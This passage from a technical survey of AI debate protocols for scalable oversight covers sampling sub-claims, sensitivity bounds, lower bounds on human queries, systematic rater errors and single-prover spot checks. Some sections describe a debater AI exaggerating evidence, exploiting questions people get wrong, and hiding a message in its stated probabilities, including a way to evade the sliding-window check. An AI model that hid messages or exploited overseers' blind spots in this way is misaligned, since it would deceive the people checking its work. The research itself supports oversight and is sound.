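| 10 | 62 billion | 1/2,048 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 743 billion |

For comparison, in an ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who picks sub-claims at random finds a single false claim among 248,832 about once in 248,832 debates. At ρ = 4, the gap of 1/4,096 is about 60 times as large as that probability, but it still shrinks by a factor of four with each further level. The protocol therefore saves human queries within each debate but needs more debates to detect the gap.

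## Debate by sampling sub-claims, and a lower bound on questions

Choosing sub-claims at random is a poor strategy for Bob when one false sub-claim among thousands can overturn an argument. It works much better if Alice may use only arguments in which a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims. In October 2026, Li and colleagues built a protocol on this restriction. Bob only has to know how the sub-claims support the claim. He doesn't have to find the flaw, as he did in the 2018 debates, or state well-judged probabilities, as in prover-estimator debate.

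In the example, an AI agent called Alice has carried out a social science research project and has to defend it. One of her claims is that a statistical modelling assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this claim if a majority of the published papers support the assumption, so each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports it.

### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive a split may be to errors. Alice answers the main question yes or no. At each level:

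1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and states whether each is true or false. If her answers do not combine to the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues with that sub-claim and Alice's answer to it.

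After d levels, a person answers the one question that remains, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her. Each debate therefore takes at most one human query. Software can repeat Bob's calculation, which prevents him from objecting to an acceptable split. Software could also play Bob's whole part, since the honest Bob only calculates and samples.

Suppose Alice says that eight of twelve papers support the assumption, when only six do. Bob draws one of the eight at random and has a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false answer could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The sensitivity limit lets him end the debate instead. Li and colleagues consider the limit natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

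The limit also deals with arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If ρ is 4, she loses immediately. She would also lose immediately if the number were prime, so an honest Alice needs a different argument.

### The linear program behind Bob's choice

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims with the property that reversing all of Alice's answers in the set changes the combined result. Fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as the stability ρ of prover-estimator debate. It is the optimal value of a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B):

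- Maximise the sum of all the weights w(B).
- No weight may be negative, and for each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it may have a total weight of at most 1.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. This one gives a weight tᵢ to each sub-claim i:

- Minimise t₁ + t₂ + ... + t_q.
- No weight may be negative, and the sub-claims in each sensitive block must have a total weight of at least 1.

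Any solution of the first program gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, and any solution of the dual gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact sensitivity.

In the vote with eight of twelve papers in favour, any two of the eight form a sensitive block. The eight split into four separate pairs, and a weight of 1 on each pair gives a total of 4. In the dual, a weight of 1/2 on each of the eight papers is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least two of them. This total is also 4, so the sensitivity is exactly 4.

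With 50 papers in favour and 49 against, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so both programs give 50. A claim that requires all n of its sub-claims (a logical AND) has sensitivity n for the same reason.

Bob draws sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights:

| Rule and Alice's answers | Answers that must be wrong | Sensitivity | Bob's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
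| Majority of 12, 8 true | At least 2 of the 8 | 4 | Each of the 8 with probability 1/8 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | At least 1 of the 50 | 50 | Each of the 50 with probability 1/50 |
| AND of n, all true | At least 1 | n | Each with probability 1/n |
| AND of n, exactly one false | The one she calls false | 1 | That one, with certainty |

The last row shows that sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. An AND can be too sensitive to affirm but easy to deny, because one counterexample is enough to deny it.

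Bob's probabilities can also be unequal. Suppose a claim requires both an official record and a majority of twelve papers, and Alice says the record and eight of the papers support it. The record alone can overturn the claim, so it needs weight 1, while each of the eight papers needs 1/2. The sensitivity is 5, and Bob draws the record with probability 1/5 and each paper with probability 1/10. If he chose among the nine with equal probability, he would check the record with probability only 1/9.

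This example also shows how the condition differs from the one in *How to Avoid Debate*, which requires the result to stay the same despite errors in any fraction ε of the answers. Li and colleagues show that such a result has sensitivity at most 1/ε. Here, one error in thirteen answers can change the result, so ε must be below 1/13. The bound 1/ε is therefore above 13, although the sensitivity is only 5.

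The combining rule has to be simple enough for Bob to solve the program. Twelve sub-claims have 4,095 non-empty subsets that might be sensitive blocks, which a computer can easily list, but 99 sub-claims have about 6 × 10²⁹. When the rule is a vote, Bob doesn't need to list the subsets, because only the number of papers in favour matters.

### The chance of catching a false claim

By Theorem 4.2, if Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever her strategy. The proof traces her error down level by level.

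Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Her answers combine to the wrong result and the correct answers to the right one, so reversing her answers in B changes the result, which makes B a sensitive block. By the dual program, the sub-claims in B have a total weight of at least 1, and all the sub-claims have a total weight of at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and when he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer. If this happens at all d levels, the person receives a question that Alice has answered wrongly, and Alice loses.

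For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the probability is at least 1/1,024. With 99 papers at each split, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that number.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a developer can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. The chance that a false claim survives m debates is at most (1 − 1/ρᵈ)ᵐ. In the example, 3,067 debates reduce it to 5 percent. If the question is n bits long, about ρᵈ ln n debates reduce it to 1/n, which is why Li and colleagues give the number of repetitions as O(ρᵈ log n). For n = 1 million, the example would need about 14,000 debates and as many human queries.

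The rule of rejecting after one loss depends on human answers always being correct. If people answered wrongly once in a thousand times, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 3,067 debates about 95 percent of the time.

Theorem 4.1 requires the honest Alice to be able to produce the splits, answer every sub-claim, and keep the sensitivity of each split at or below ρ. With twelve sub-claims per split and five levels, she answers 60 sub-claims per debate, although the full tree has 248,832 leaves. This reduces her work only if she can answer a high-level sub-claim without working through everything below it.

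The proof also requires each split to be valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim. Otherwise Alice could pick twelve papers that favour her side and report all of them truthfully. Li and colleagues assign this check to the combining rule, which may reject a split, and require that a person can easily verify the rule is sound. If people must confirm every split themselves, a debate with five levels takes six human judgments instead of one.

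### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does. When Alice's answer is true and she has a suitable argument, honesty wins every debate whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better. When her answer is false and the debate is repeated enough times, Bob wins almost every time by sampling sub-claims at random, whatever Alice does, so he has almost nothing to gain from another strategy. The term fits Bob less well in a single debate, because if he knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better to pick it than to draw one at random.

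Bob's probabilities depend only on the combining rule and the answers Alice has just given, so unlike in prover-estimator debate, he doesn't need to know her strategy or have trained against it. Theorem 4.2 also holds for each question separately, so Alice gains nothing by saving her lies for questions where Bob is weak. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they report no experiments.

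Honesty is no longer the best strategy if the honest argument's sensitivity exceeds the limit, ρ. Suppose exactly seven of twelve papers support a true claim and ρ is 4. If Alice reports seven, the sensitivity is 7 and she loses. If she falsely adds an eighth, the sensitivity falls to 4, and in a debate with one level she wins unless Bob draws the false paper, which happens one time in eight. After eleven debates, enough to catch a false main claim with 95 percent probability, she still has a 23 percent chance of never having lost. The theorem permits this because her answer to the main question is correct, but training on such debates would reward her for exaggerating evidence. A developer could raise the limit to 7, but would then need to run more debates.

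### Why no checker can ask far fewer questions

Theorem 5.1 shows that no protocol can check the same argument with far fewer questions if asking is the only way to learn what people think. To make the result as strong as possible, Li and colleagues merge the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. They assume that every split has sensitivity at least ρ when the answers are correct, and that no two leaves have the same question. Then for any checker that asks m questions, some alternative set of human opinions reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ.

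For example, in the vote with eight of twelve papers in favour, we can divide the eight into four pairs, choose one pair at random, and change human opinion about both papers in it. This makes the claim false. Each paper had at most a 1/4 chance of changing, so a checker that asks about m papers has at most an m/4 chance of asking about a changed one. If it asks about neither changed paper, it gets the same answers as before. Alice can also send the same messages as before, so the checker gives the same verdict, which is now wrong.

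With more levels, the same random choice repeats inside each sub-claim that has to change. A leaf changes only if the choice at every level includes the branch leading to it, which happens with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. A checker with m questions therefore has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about a changed leaf. For other combining rules, the block weights w(B) give the probabilities for the random choice, just as the dual weights give Bob's probabilities.

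A checker that is wrong with probability at most ε must accept with probability at least 1 − ε when the claim is true and at most ε when it is false. These two probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error of 5 percent, the lower bound is 922 questions. The sampling protocol uses 3,067, so a better protocol could reduce that number by at most about 70 percent.

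The fractions in the definition matter for this bound because counting only separate groups can underestimate how quickly the sensitivity grows over several levels. If ten of twelve papers are in favour, a lie must affect four, and the ten contain only two separate groups of four, but the fractional value is 10/4 = 2.5. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, describe a six-variable function with at most four separate blocks. When copies of the function feed into one another, the number of blocks grows by a factor that approaches 4.5 per level, not 4. The fractional measure multiplies exactly under fairly general conditions, and Li and colleagues note that this earlier theory leads to the same ρᵈ.

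They also identify the dual program with a measure Aaronson introduced in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, the number of random checks needed to verify a claimed input. Aaronson showed that a checker who fixes the probability of each question in advance needs at most a constant factor more questions than one who adapts to the answers, so Bob loses little by using simple random draws.

The bound applies to a particular argument, not to the question being debated. Searching through ranges of factors is a long way to argue that a number is prime, but a primality test can support the same conclusion without a search. The bound can also fail if leaves repeat a question. If all twelve papers rely on one dataset and every leaf is about whether that dataset is sound, one answer settles them all. The bound also requires human opinion to be a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol that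 needs only one query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and cheaters have limited computing power, but nobody has such a description of human judgment.

### Whose questions the bound counts

The 2023 protocol for exact answers uses a single human query. This is compatible with a lower bound of ρᵈ because the bound counts all questions to the oracle, whether from Bob or the judge. An honest Bob may query the oracle about all qᵈ leaves to find the false one, but his queries are only predictions of what people would say.

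In the sampling protocol, Bob makes no predictions and people answer every question. A developer could also combine the two protocols. Bob would draw 3,067 paths through Alice's argument, predict the human answer at the end of each, and send a leaf to a person only if his prediction differs from her answer. If his predictions are perfect, one human query is enough to expose a lie, and he needs far fewer predictions than if he worked through the whole tree. For q = 12, ρ = 4 and d = 5, with a 95 percent chance of catching a false claim in the two versions that sample:

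| Protocol | Human queries | Bob's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3,067 | 0 |
| 2023 protocol on the full tree | 1 | Up to 248,832 |
| Sampling, with Bob's predictions as a filter | 1 | 3,067 |

The filter still works if Bob makes mistakes, as long as they are unrelated to Alice's. If he predicts correctly 99 percent of the time, he disagrees with an honest Alice at about 31 of the 3,067 leaves. People can correct these false alarms by answering all 31 questions, which takes about a hundredth of the human effort of full sampling. Bob also misses one false leaf in a hundred, but he can compensate by drawing about 1 percent more paths.

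If Bob shares Alice's mistakes, sampling more paths does not help. Suppose both debaters learned from the same data that it is acceptable for a researcher to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report the most surprising one. A person would reject the analysis, but Bob predicts approval and never sends them the question. His predictions contain no information about Alice's error, and the whole lower bound of ρᵈ applies to the human queries.

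Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, and calculated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The errors of two debaters trained from one model may well be more correlated than that. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which lists debate among the methods that rely on models checking other models, notes that agreement between two models does not show whether they are both correct or share an error.

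Developers can measure the problem by asking people about a random sample of the leaves on which Alice and Bob agree. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) similarly uses a limited number of human checks to correct averages estimated from model judgments. If such checks show that Bob is reliable on a familiar type of question, such as whether a study had a control group, his predictions can replace most human answers of that type.

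For a single verdict, however, a low average error rate is not enough, because Alice may choose an argument that depends on the rare questions that both debaters get wrong. If only one in 1,024 of the paths Bob draws reaches such a question, people who check 300 of the leaves he reaches have a 75 percent chance of finding no errors. They would have to check 3,067 leaves to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, as many as if Bob had made no predictions.

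## Errors that more questions do not remove

The stochastic oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a fresh random answer every time the judge asks. This fits a developer who picks a new rater at random from a very large population each time, but not one who asks the same rater again, because that person will usually repeat the first answer.

Suppose a developer needs 59,000 answers to one question (the reduced count for K = 1 and D = 20) and gets them by asking 590 employees 100 times each. If they all repeat their first answers, the developer has learned only what 590 people think. If 75 percent of people support an answer, the typical sampling error is 1.8 percentage points, which is ten times the error with 59,000 separate people and almost three times the error the protocol permits.

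The developer could instead define human judgment as the opinion of those 590 employees. The judge could then ask each of them once and know the exact share who say yes. A dispute would need at most 590 answers, even if the printed formula gives 19.9 million. However, the debaters would have to predict the panel's split to within about four people, and the verdict would depend on what those particular people believe.

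### A mistake that most raters share

Asking more people measures more precisely how opinion divides, but it doesn't correct the opinion. Suppose one study in the caffeine review left out every student who dropped out halfway, and only 30 percent of raters notice this clear flaw. With 20 million answers, the judge learns that the share who notice is very close to 30 percent. If Alice states 30 percent, she is honest by the rules of the protocol and wins any dispute about it. The flawed study then stays in the review in 70 percent of runs.

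Majority votes, which reduced the number of human answers in the contract example, make this worse. If the instructions take the majority view of 101 raters, the review keeps the flawed study in more than 9,999 runs out of 10,000, because the minority of raters who answer correctly are outvoted. Asking a different group of raters, such as statisticians, or mentioning dropouts in the question would help.

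Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation, which someone could in principle carry out in full by following every branch. Debate therefore passes on systematic human errors in that computation. He separates the question of whether the full computation is safe, even after small changes, from the question of whether training for debate produces that computation or a slightly changed version of it. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no" before training begins. His example is safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

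One assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people actually judge. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use.) Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in methods like debate.

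Training can also make the problem worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A debater rewarded for convincing people has an incentive to look for questions those people get wrong.

People may approve a false conclusion even if they are wrong about very few questions. Suppose an argument has five levels, each claim rests on a majority of twelve sub-claims, and Alice says that eight of the twelve are true. To defend a false conclusion, she has to lie about two of the sub-claims under each false claim. After five levels, she is lying about 2⁵ = 32 of the 248,832 questions at the bottom. If people get those 32 questions wrong too, she wins every debate, even if they answer the other 99.98 percent correctly and no matter how often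 Bob samples or how many people answer.

Shared causes reduce the number further. If several of the twelve papers use the same flawed dataset and people wrongly trust it, that one mistake produces several wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Giving Bob the right to reject answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues regarded random answers as only a partial model of human fallibility. They ended their 2023 paper with the open problem of whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong on some questions, and suggested two versions of it. In one, the oracle can be wrong on any questions, but only on a limited number of them. In the other, it is wrong on a random selection of questions, and its answers to those can be arbitrarily bad.

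*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, takes up the first version. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The proposed remedy is an extra right for Bob, who disputes Alice's claim:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as rejected.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
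3. The rule may reject at most a fraction ε of questions.

If people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, Bob can reject those questions and put in the correct answers, so a false claim cannot rely on human mistakes. If Alice and Bob both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds whichever fraction ε of the answers is wrong.

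Alice can lose when her claim is true if Bob may reject some of the evidence for it. If eight of twelve papers support a claim and Bob may reject one, seven remain and Alice still has a majority. If he may reject two, only six remain and she loses. If a contract needs all 500 of its clauses to be good, it fails when Bob may reject just one, even if every clause is good.

It is harder to decide what ε is a fraction of. One option is the questions that people normally receive. People may well be right on 99 percent of those, but a debater can steer towards strange questions that all belong to the remaining 1 percent. This option also lets Bob reject too much. The 500 clauses of one contract are a tiny share of all the questions people could receive, so Bob could reject every one of them. A commenter made a similar point about whether a given computer program ever stops. Bob could reject every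 answer relevant to that program, because such answers are a tiny share of the answers about all programs.

The other option is the range of questions that trained debaters actually ask people. A developer can observe these questions, and the limit on Bob then constrains him. But it is much harder to defend the assumption that people are right about nearly all of these questions, because the debaters chose them.

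Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to give teams of experts more time to answer a sample of the questions. If they find no mistakes in 299 randomly chosen answers, the error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, as long as the experts don't share the raters' mistakes. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. This sets ε near the highest value at which the debates are still useful, but the true error rate may be higher.

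Bob's rule is also too large to write down, since it covers every possible question. The post solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The developer asks Cliff whether to reject each question that comes up, and resets him after every answer so he cannot adapt. The developer also tests him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. None of this uses human answers. But Cliff has to know in advance which questions matter, and the post does not settle how debaters with limited computing power could know this.

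### One prover is enough for robust tasks

Arguments that still hold when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong also need no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi define this robustness exactly. If 500 human questions are all fixed in advance and ε = 5 percent, changing any 25 answers must leave the output the same. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition recomputes the later questions after each changed answer and limits the total number of changes.

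They prove four theorems about a single prover who wants to convince a judge of the output:

| Theorem | Type of task | Computing power of a dishonest prover | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Robust, questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | Proportional to σ/ε |
| 4.5 | Robust, questions in d levels that build on each other | Unlimited | About σd/ε, up to logarithmic factors |
| 4.10 | Robust, either kind of question | Polynomial | 2/ε |
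| 5.4 | Any, but the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial | 1 |

In the first two, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ). The third has the simplest protocol:

1. The prover carries out the whole task, predicting every human answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers. The prover can't change the list afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
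2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the instructions, with these answers, produce the claimed output.
3. The judge picks 2/ε places in the list at random. The prover reveals the question and answer at each place, and people answer the same questions.
4. The judge accepts if every answer matches.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, and the probability that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most 1/e², or about 13.5 percent. The theorem states a looser bound of one half. For ε = 5 percent, one run takes 40 human queries. Two runs take 80 in total and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to under 2 percent. The number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the task.

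The judge accepts only if every sampled answer matches, so the prover has to predict people very well. An honest prover who is right 99 percent of the time passes 80 checks with probability 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. The judge can avoid most of these failures by asking more questions and allowing some mismatches. With 250 checks and up to six mismatches allowed, the same honest prover fails less than 2 percent of the time, and a prover with more than 5 percent wrong answers passes less than 4 percent of the time.

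A robust task can also tolerate human mistakes, but they count toward the same error limit as the prover's lies. Suppose a task with fixed questions gives the right output as long as at most 5 percent of the answers differ from the truth, and people are wrong on 2 percent. The judge then has to catch any prover who falsifies more than 3 percent, which takes 67 checks per run instead of 40. If people are wrong on 5 percent or more, no number of checks is enough. The fraction of wrong answers is measured over the questions in the task itself, so a developer who writes the instructions has some control over it. A dishonest prover has less freedom here than Alice has when she chooses her own sub-claims.

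Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgment is prone to error, and they think an output that depends on every answer being right has little meaning. They expect that developers can make many tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority answer of several people. They leave open which realistic tasks qualify.

The 500-clause contract shows the limits of redundancy. If 101 lawyers judge each clause and 90 percent approve, the instructions contain 50,500 human questions. The clause with the least support will typically have about 82 approvals, so changing 32 answers is enough to get the contract rejected. The task is therefore robust only for ε up to about 0.06 percent, which requires some 3,300 checks per run. The prover would also have to predict what each lawyer says about each clause. A prover who knows only that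 90 percent approve gets one answer in ten wrong, more than a hundred times the permitted share. The method therefore suits questions with predictable answers, while questions that divide opinion still require a protocol that deals in probabilities. A majority vote also does not correct a mistake that most lawyers make, though rephrasing the question might if the wording caused the mistake.

The last theorem does not require robustness, but it makes the strong assumption that the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial G and all the answers in another, F, and commits to both. If every answer is right, F(u) equals O(G(u)) at every point u, and the judge tests this at one random point. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a small fraction of points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible points,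 an F that contains a wrong answer passes with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. Developers can put a database into this form. But G(u) at a random point is almost never a question in any language, so a person could not answer it.

### Why robustness limits sensitivity

Li and colleagues prove in a footnote that the fractional block sensitivity of an ε-robust task is at most 1/ε. If the task has ℓ answers, every set of answers whose reversal changes the result contains more than εℓ answers. Giving each answer the weight 1/(εℓ) therefore gives every such set a total weight of at least 1, as the dual program requires. The weights of all the answers add up to ℓ × 1/(εℓ) = 1/ε.

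With 500 answers and ε = 5 percent, at least 26 answers must change to reverse the result. Each answer has a weight of 1/25, so the weights total 20. Because the weights are equal, Bob draws each answer with the same probability, as the judge does when making random spot checks. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the equal-weight special case of their condition for a single split. Their debate also lets Alice choose the splits as she goes, whereas the single prover must follow a circuit fixed at the start.

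### Bias inside the tolerance

Holland and colleagues study how a debater could use the small errors that the noisy protocol tolerates. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. She can argue correctly that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at the cause.

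In this model, the hidden message is a single yes or no. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the message is "yes" and subtracts it if the message is "no". When Δ is below 1/(16D), this barely affects the result. If an honest run of the instructions would end in "yes" 80 percent of the time, she wins between 78.7 and 81.4 percent of debates against an honest Bob. A larger bias is riskier. At Δ = 1/(2D), Bob's threshold for aborting, he objects about half the time in a single round, and she then almost always loses.

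The judge sees only the sampled answers, which have a slight bias Δ towards 1 or 0 depending on the message. Holland and colleagues prove that the information these answers reveal about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the message. (Their discussion of the result has ΔT, but the proof gives Δ²T.) With D = 150, the largest safe bias is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.8 million rounds. The theorem also requires uncertain answers in every round, so steps with a fixed result don't contribute. In the example task with 500 human questions, the sampled answers would reveal about 0.00025 bits of a one-bit message if opinion on every question were evenly divided. With D = 20, which reduced the number of human answers, the figure rises to about 0.014 bits.

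The stated probabilities can reveal much more. If Alice estimates from 1,000 predicted answers, an honest estimate has three decimal places, such as 0.750. With Δ = 0.0003, she states 0.7503 for "yes" and 0.7497 for "no", and anyone who knows the scheme can read the message from a single number. Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen when Bob aborts, because the judge then sees the disputed probability. A developer who stores all the stated probabilities for later audits would expose the message in every round. Rounding the probabilities to fewer digits would help, and Holland and colleagues mention reporting precision as something to adjust.

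The paper's own remedy is a sliding-window check, which lets Bob object to Alice's average deviation over the last W rounds as well as to a single probability. Averaging partly cancels random errors but not a constant bias, so the check detects a bias of 1/(D√W) or more. An Alice with such a bias wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5.

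Unlike a shared mistake, this bias shrinks when people answer more questions, but reducing it takes a large number of answers. When Bob objects to a window, the judge must measure opinion in all W rounds, with 192 D² ln(100W) samples for each. To detect a bias of 1/(16D), the window must cover 256 rounds. If every round is a human question and K = 1, that takes about 44 million answers per question, or 11 billion in total, compared with 19.9 million for an ordinary dispute. Using Hoeffding's inequality and setting D = 20 reduces the total to about 15 million. Halving the smallest detectable bias requires a window four times as long and at least four times as many answers.

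Alice can also get around the check by reversing the direction of the bias in every second round. Her average deviation then stays near zero, but a reader who knows the pattern can still decode the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check protects against the constant bias they studied, not that it rules out hidden messages.

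## What one reliable verdict costs under each protocol

The published counts of human judgments are hard to compare because each theorem uses its own quantities: T for the written-out protocols, K for noisy answers, and ρ and d for split arguments. The papers don't give counts for a common task, so the figures below are new calculations from their theorems.

The task is to decide whether a school-meals programme raised attendance. Everyone agrees that the answer is yes if the programme raised attendance in a majority of nine regions. Each region's result is decided by a majority of nine studies, and a study counts as support if it passes a majority of nine quality questions, such as whether it had a control group. People therefore have 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 questions to answer. In every vote, six of the nine answers agree. Changing two of those six would reverse the result, so the sensitivity is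 ρ = 6/2 = 3 at each of the d = 3 levels, and ρᵈ = 27.

### Exact answers

People who read everything answer 729 questions. They can answer fewer by stopping each vote once five of the nine answers agree. If they take the answers in random order, the fifth agreeing answer comes on average at position 5 × 10/7 ≈ 7.14, which reduces the total to about 7.14³ ≈ 364.

With one AI system and no debate, people can be certain to catch a wrong answer. Alice names five regions that support her answer, five studies for each region and five questions for each study, and people check all 5³ = 125 questions. If her answer is wrong, at most four regions support it, so at least one of her five is false. The same is true of the studies behind that region and the questions behind that study, so checking every question finds the error.

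The written-out protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs at most one human query. Alice writes down 729 predicted answers and the results of 91 votes (81 for studies, nine for regions and one overall). Bob names one of these 820 entries. Software recounts the entry if it is a vote, and one person checks it if it is an answer. To predict all 729 answers correctly 95 percent of the time, Alice can be wrong on only about one question in 14,000.

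The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues needs more human answers:

1. If Alice's overall answer is wrong, at least two of the six regions she counts in her favour are false. Bob draws one of the six at random, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/3.
2. The same holds for studies and for questions. A single debate therefore exposes her with probability at least (1/3)³ = 1/27.
3. She survives m debates with probability at most (26/27)ᵐ. This is just above 1 percent for m = 122 and just below it for m = 123.

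A developer who wants to catch false claims with 99 percent probability therefore needs 123 human answers before accepting a claim. Exposing a lie usually takes fewer, because the developer can stop at Alice's first loss, which comes after 27 debates or fewer on average.

Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that a checker with a 1 percent error rate needs at least (1 − 0.02) × 27 = 26.46 questions, which rounds up to 27. The sampling protocol needs about 4.6 times as many because its draws are independent and often overlap.

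On this task, sampling needs almost as many questions as the 125 that give certainty. It becomes useful when each vote has more items. With 99 items in each vote and 66 in agreement, there are 970,299 bottom-level questions, and naming a bare majority of 50 at each level still leaves 125,000. Bob has to find one of at least 17 false items among 66, so ρ is 66/17 ≈ 3.9, and 268 debates are enough for 99 percent.

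The number of debates needed depends on the argument's form as well as its size. If the programme counted as a success only if all 729 answers were yes, ρᵈ would be 729 and sampling would take 3,355 debates, several times the 729 answers needed to check everything. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that any written proof can be split by repeatedly halving its transcript and claiming that both halves are correct. That split always works, but it requires every answer to be yes, so a developer who wants to save human answers has to find a better one.

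The figure of 123 also assumes that an honest Alice makes no mistakes. If she mispredicts one question in a hundred, she loses at least one of 123 debates about 71 percent of the time. The developer then has to allow some losses and distinguish a 1 percent loss rate from a rate of at least 3.7 percent. This takes about 650 debates, with up to 13 losses allowed, and requires nearly as many human answers as reading everything would.

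A single prover with random spot checks, as in *How to Avoid Debate*, requires a number of human judgments between these figures. Reversing the overall result takes at least 2³ = 8 wrong answers, so a random check finds one with probability at least 8/729. Finding one with 99 percent confidence takes 418 checks, or 318 if the judge never repeats a question. Sampling through a debate takes fewer judgments because Bob checks only the answers that support Alice's side. But spot checks need no second AI system, and on a task this small the prover can send the whole list of answers without any cryptography.

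Prover-estimator debate takes one human query per debate but doesn't produce a verdict on a particular claim. An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/81 on average, so Bob's permitted error η must be below 1/81. The published limit on the debaters' work over all three rounds is then more than 2 × 10¹⁴ × n, where n is the length of the question, not counting an unstated constant factor. Writing down 729 answers takes far less work, so the protocol only makes sense for arguments too large to write out.

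### Noisy answers

The number of human judgments the noisy protocol needs depends on K. If people are nearly unanimous on every question, the definition of stability gives an upper bound on K. When answers that were certain are each allowed to be wrong with probability at most δ, the definition limits the probability of error to 3δ for the result of a study, 9δ for the result of a region, and 27δ for the overall result. So K is at most ρᵈ = 27.

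With the published constants, D = 150 × 27 = 4,050, and a disputed question requires 192 × 4,050² × ln 100 ≈ 14.5 billion human queries, which is more than the world's population. The task has only 729 questions. If each person has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, asking one person per question takes 729 queries and gives the right verdict at least 99.7 percent of the time.

The tightened constants (Hoeffding's inequality and D = 20K = 540) reduce the number of human judgments to 32 × 540² × ln 100 ≈ 43 million, which is still about 59,000 times as many as direct reading requires.

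Most of the remaining excess comes from the bound on K. Stability allows for errors that occur together, as when Bob denies two studies in the same draw. In the noisy protocol, the joint random numbers prevent this. Alice can misstate each probability by a little, and can react to earlier draws, but no answer has more than a 1/D chance of being reversed by her misstatement, whatever happened before. A vote goes wrong only if at least two of its six agreeing answers are reversed. If each is reversed with probability δ, the chance of this is

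1 − (1 − δ)⁶ − 6δ(1 − δ)⁵.

With D = 20, δ is at most 5 percent, and the errors shrink at every level:

| Result | Largest chance that it is reversed |
|---|---|
| One answer | 5.0% |
| One study | 3.3% |
| One region | 1.5% |
| The whole task | 0.3% |

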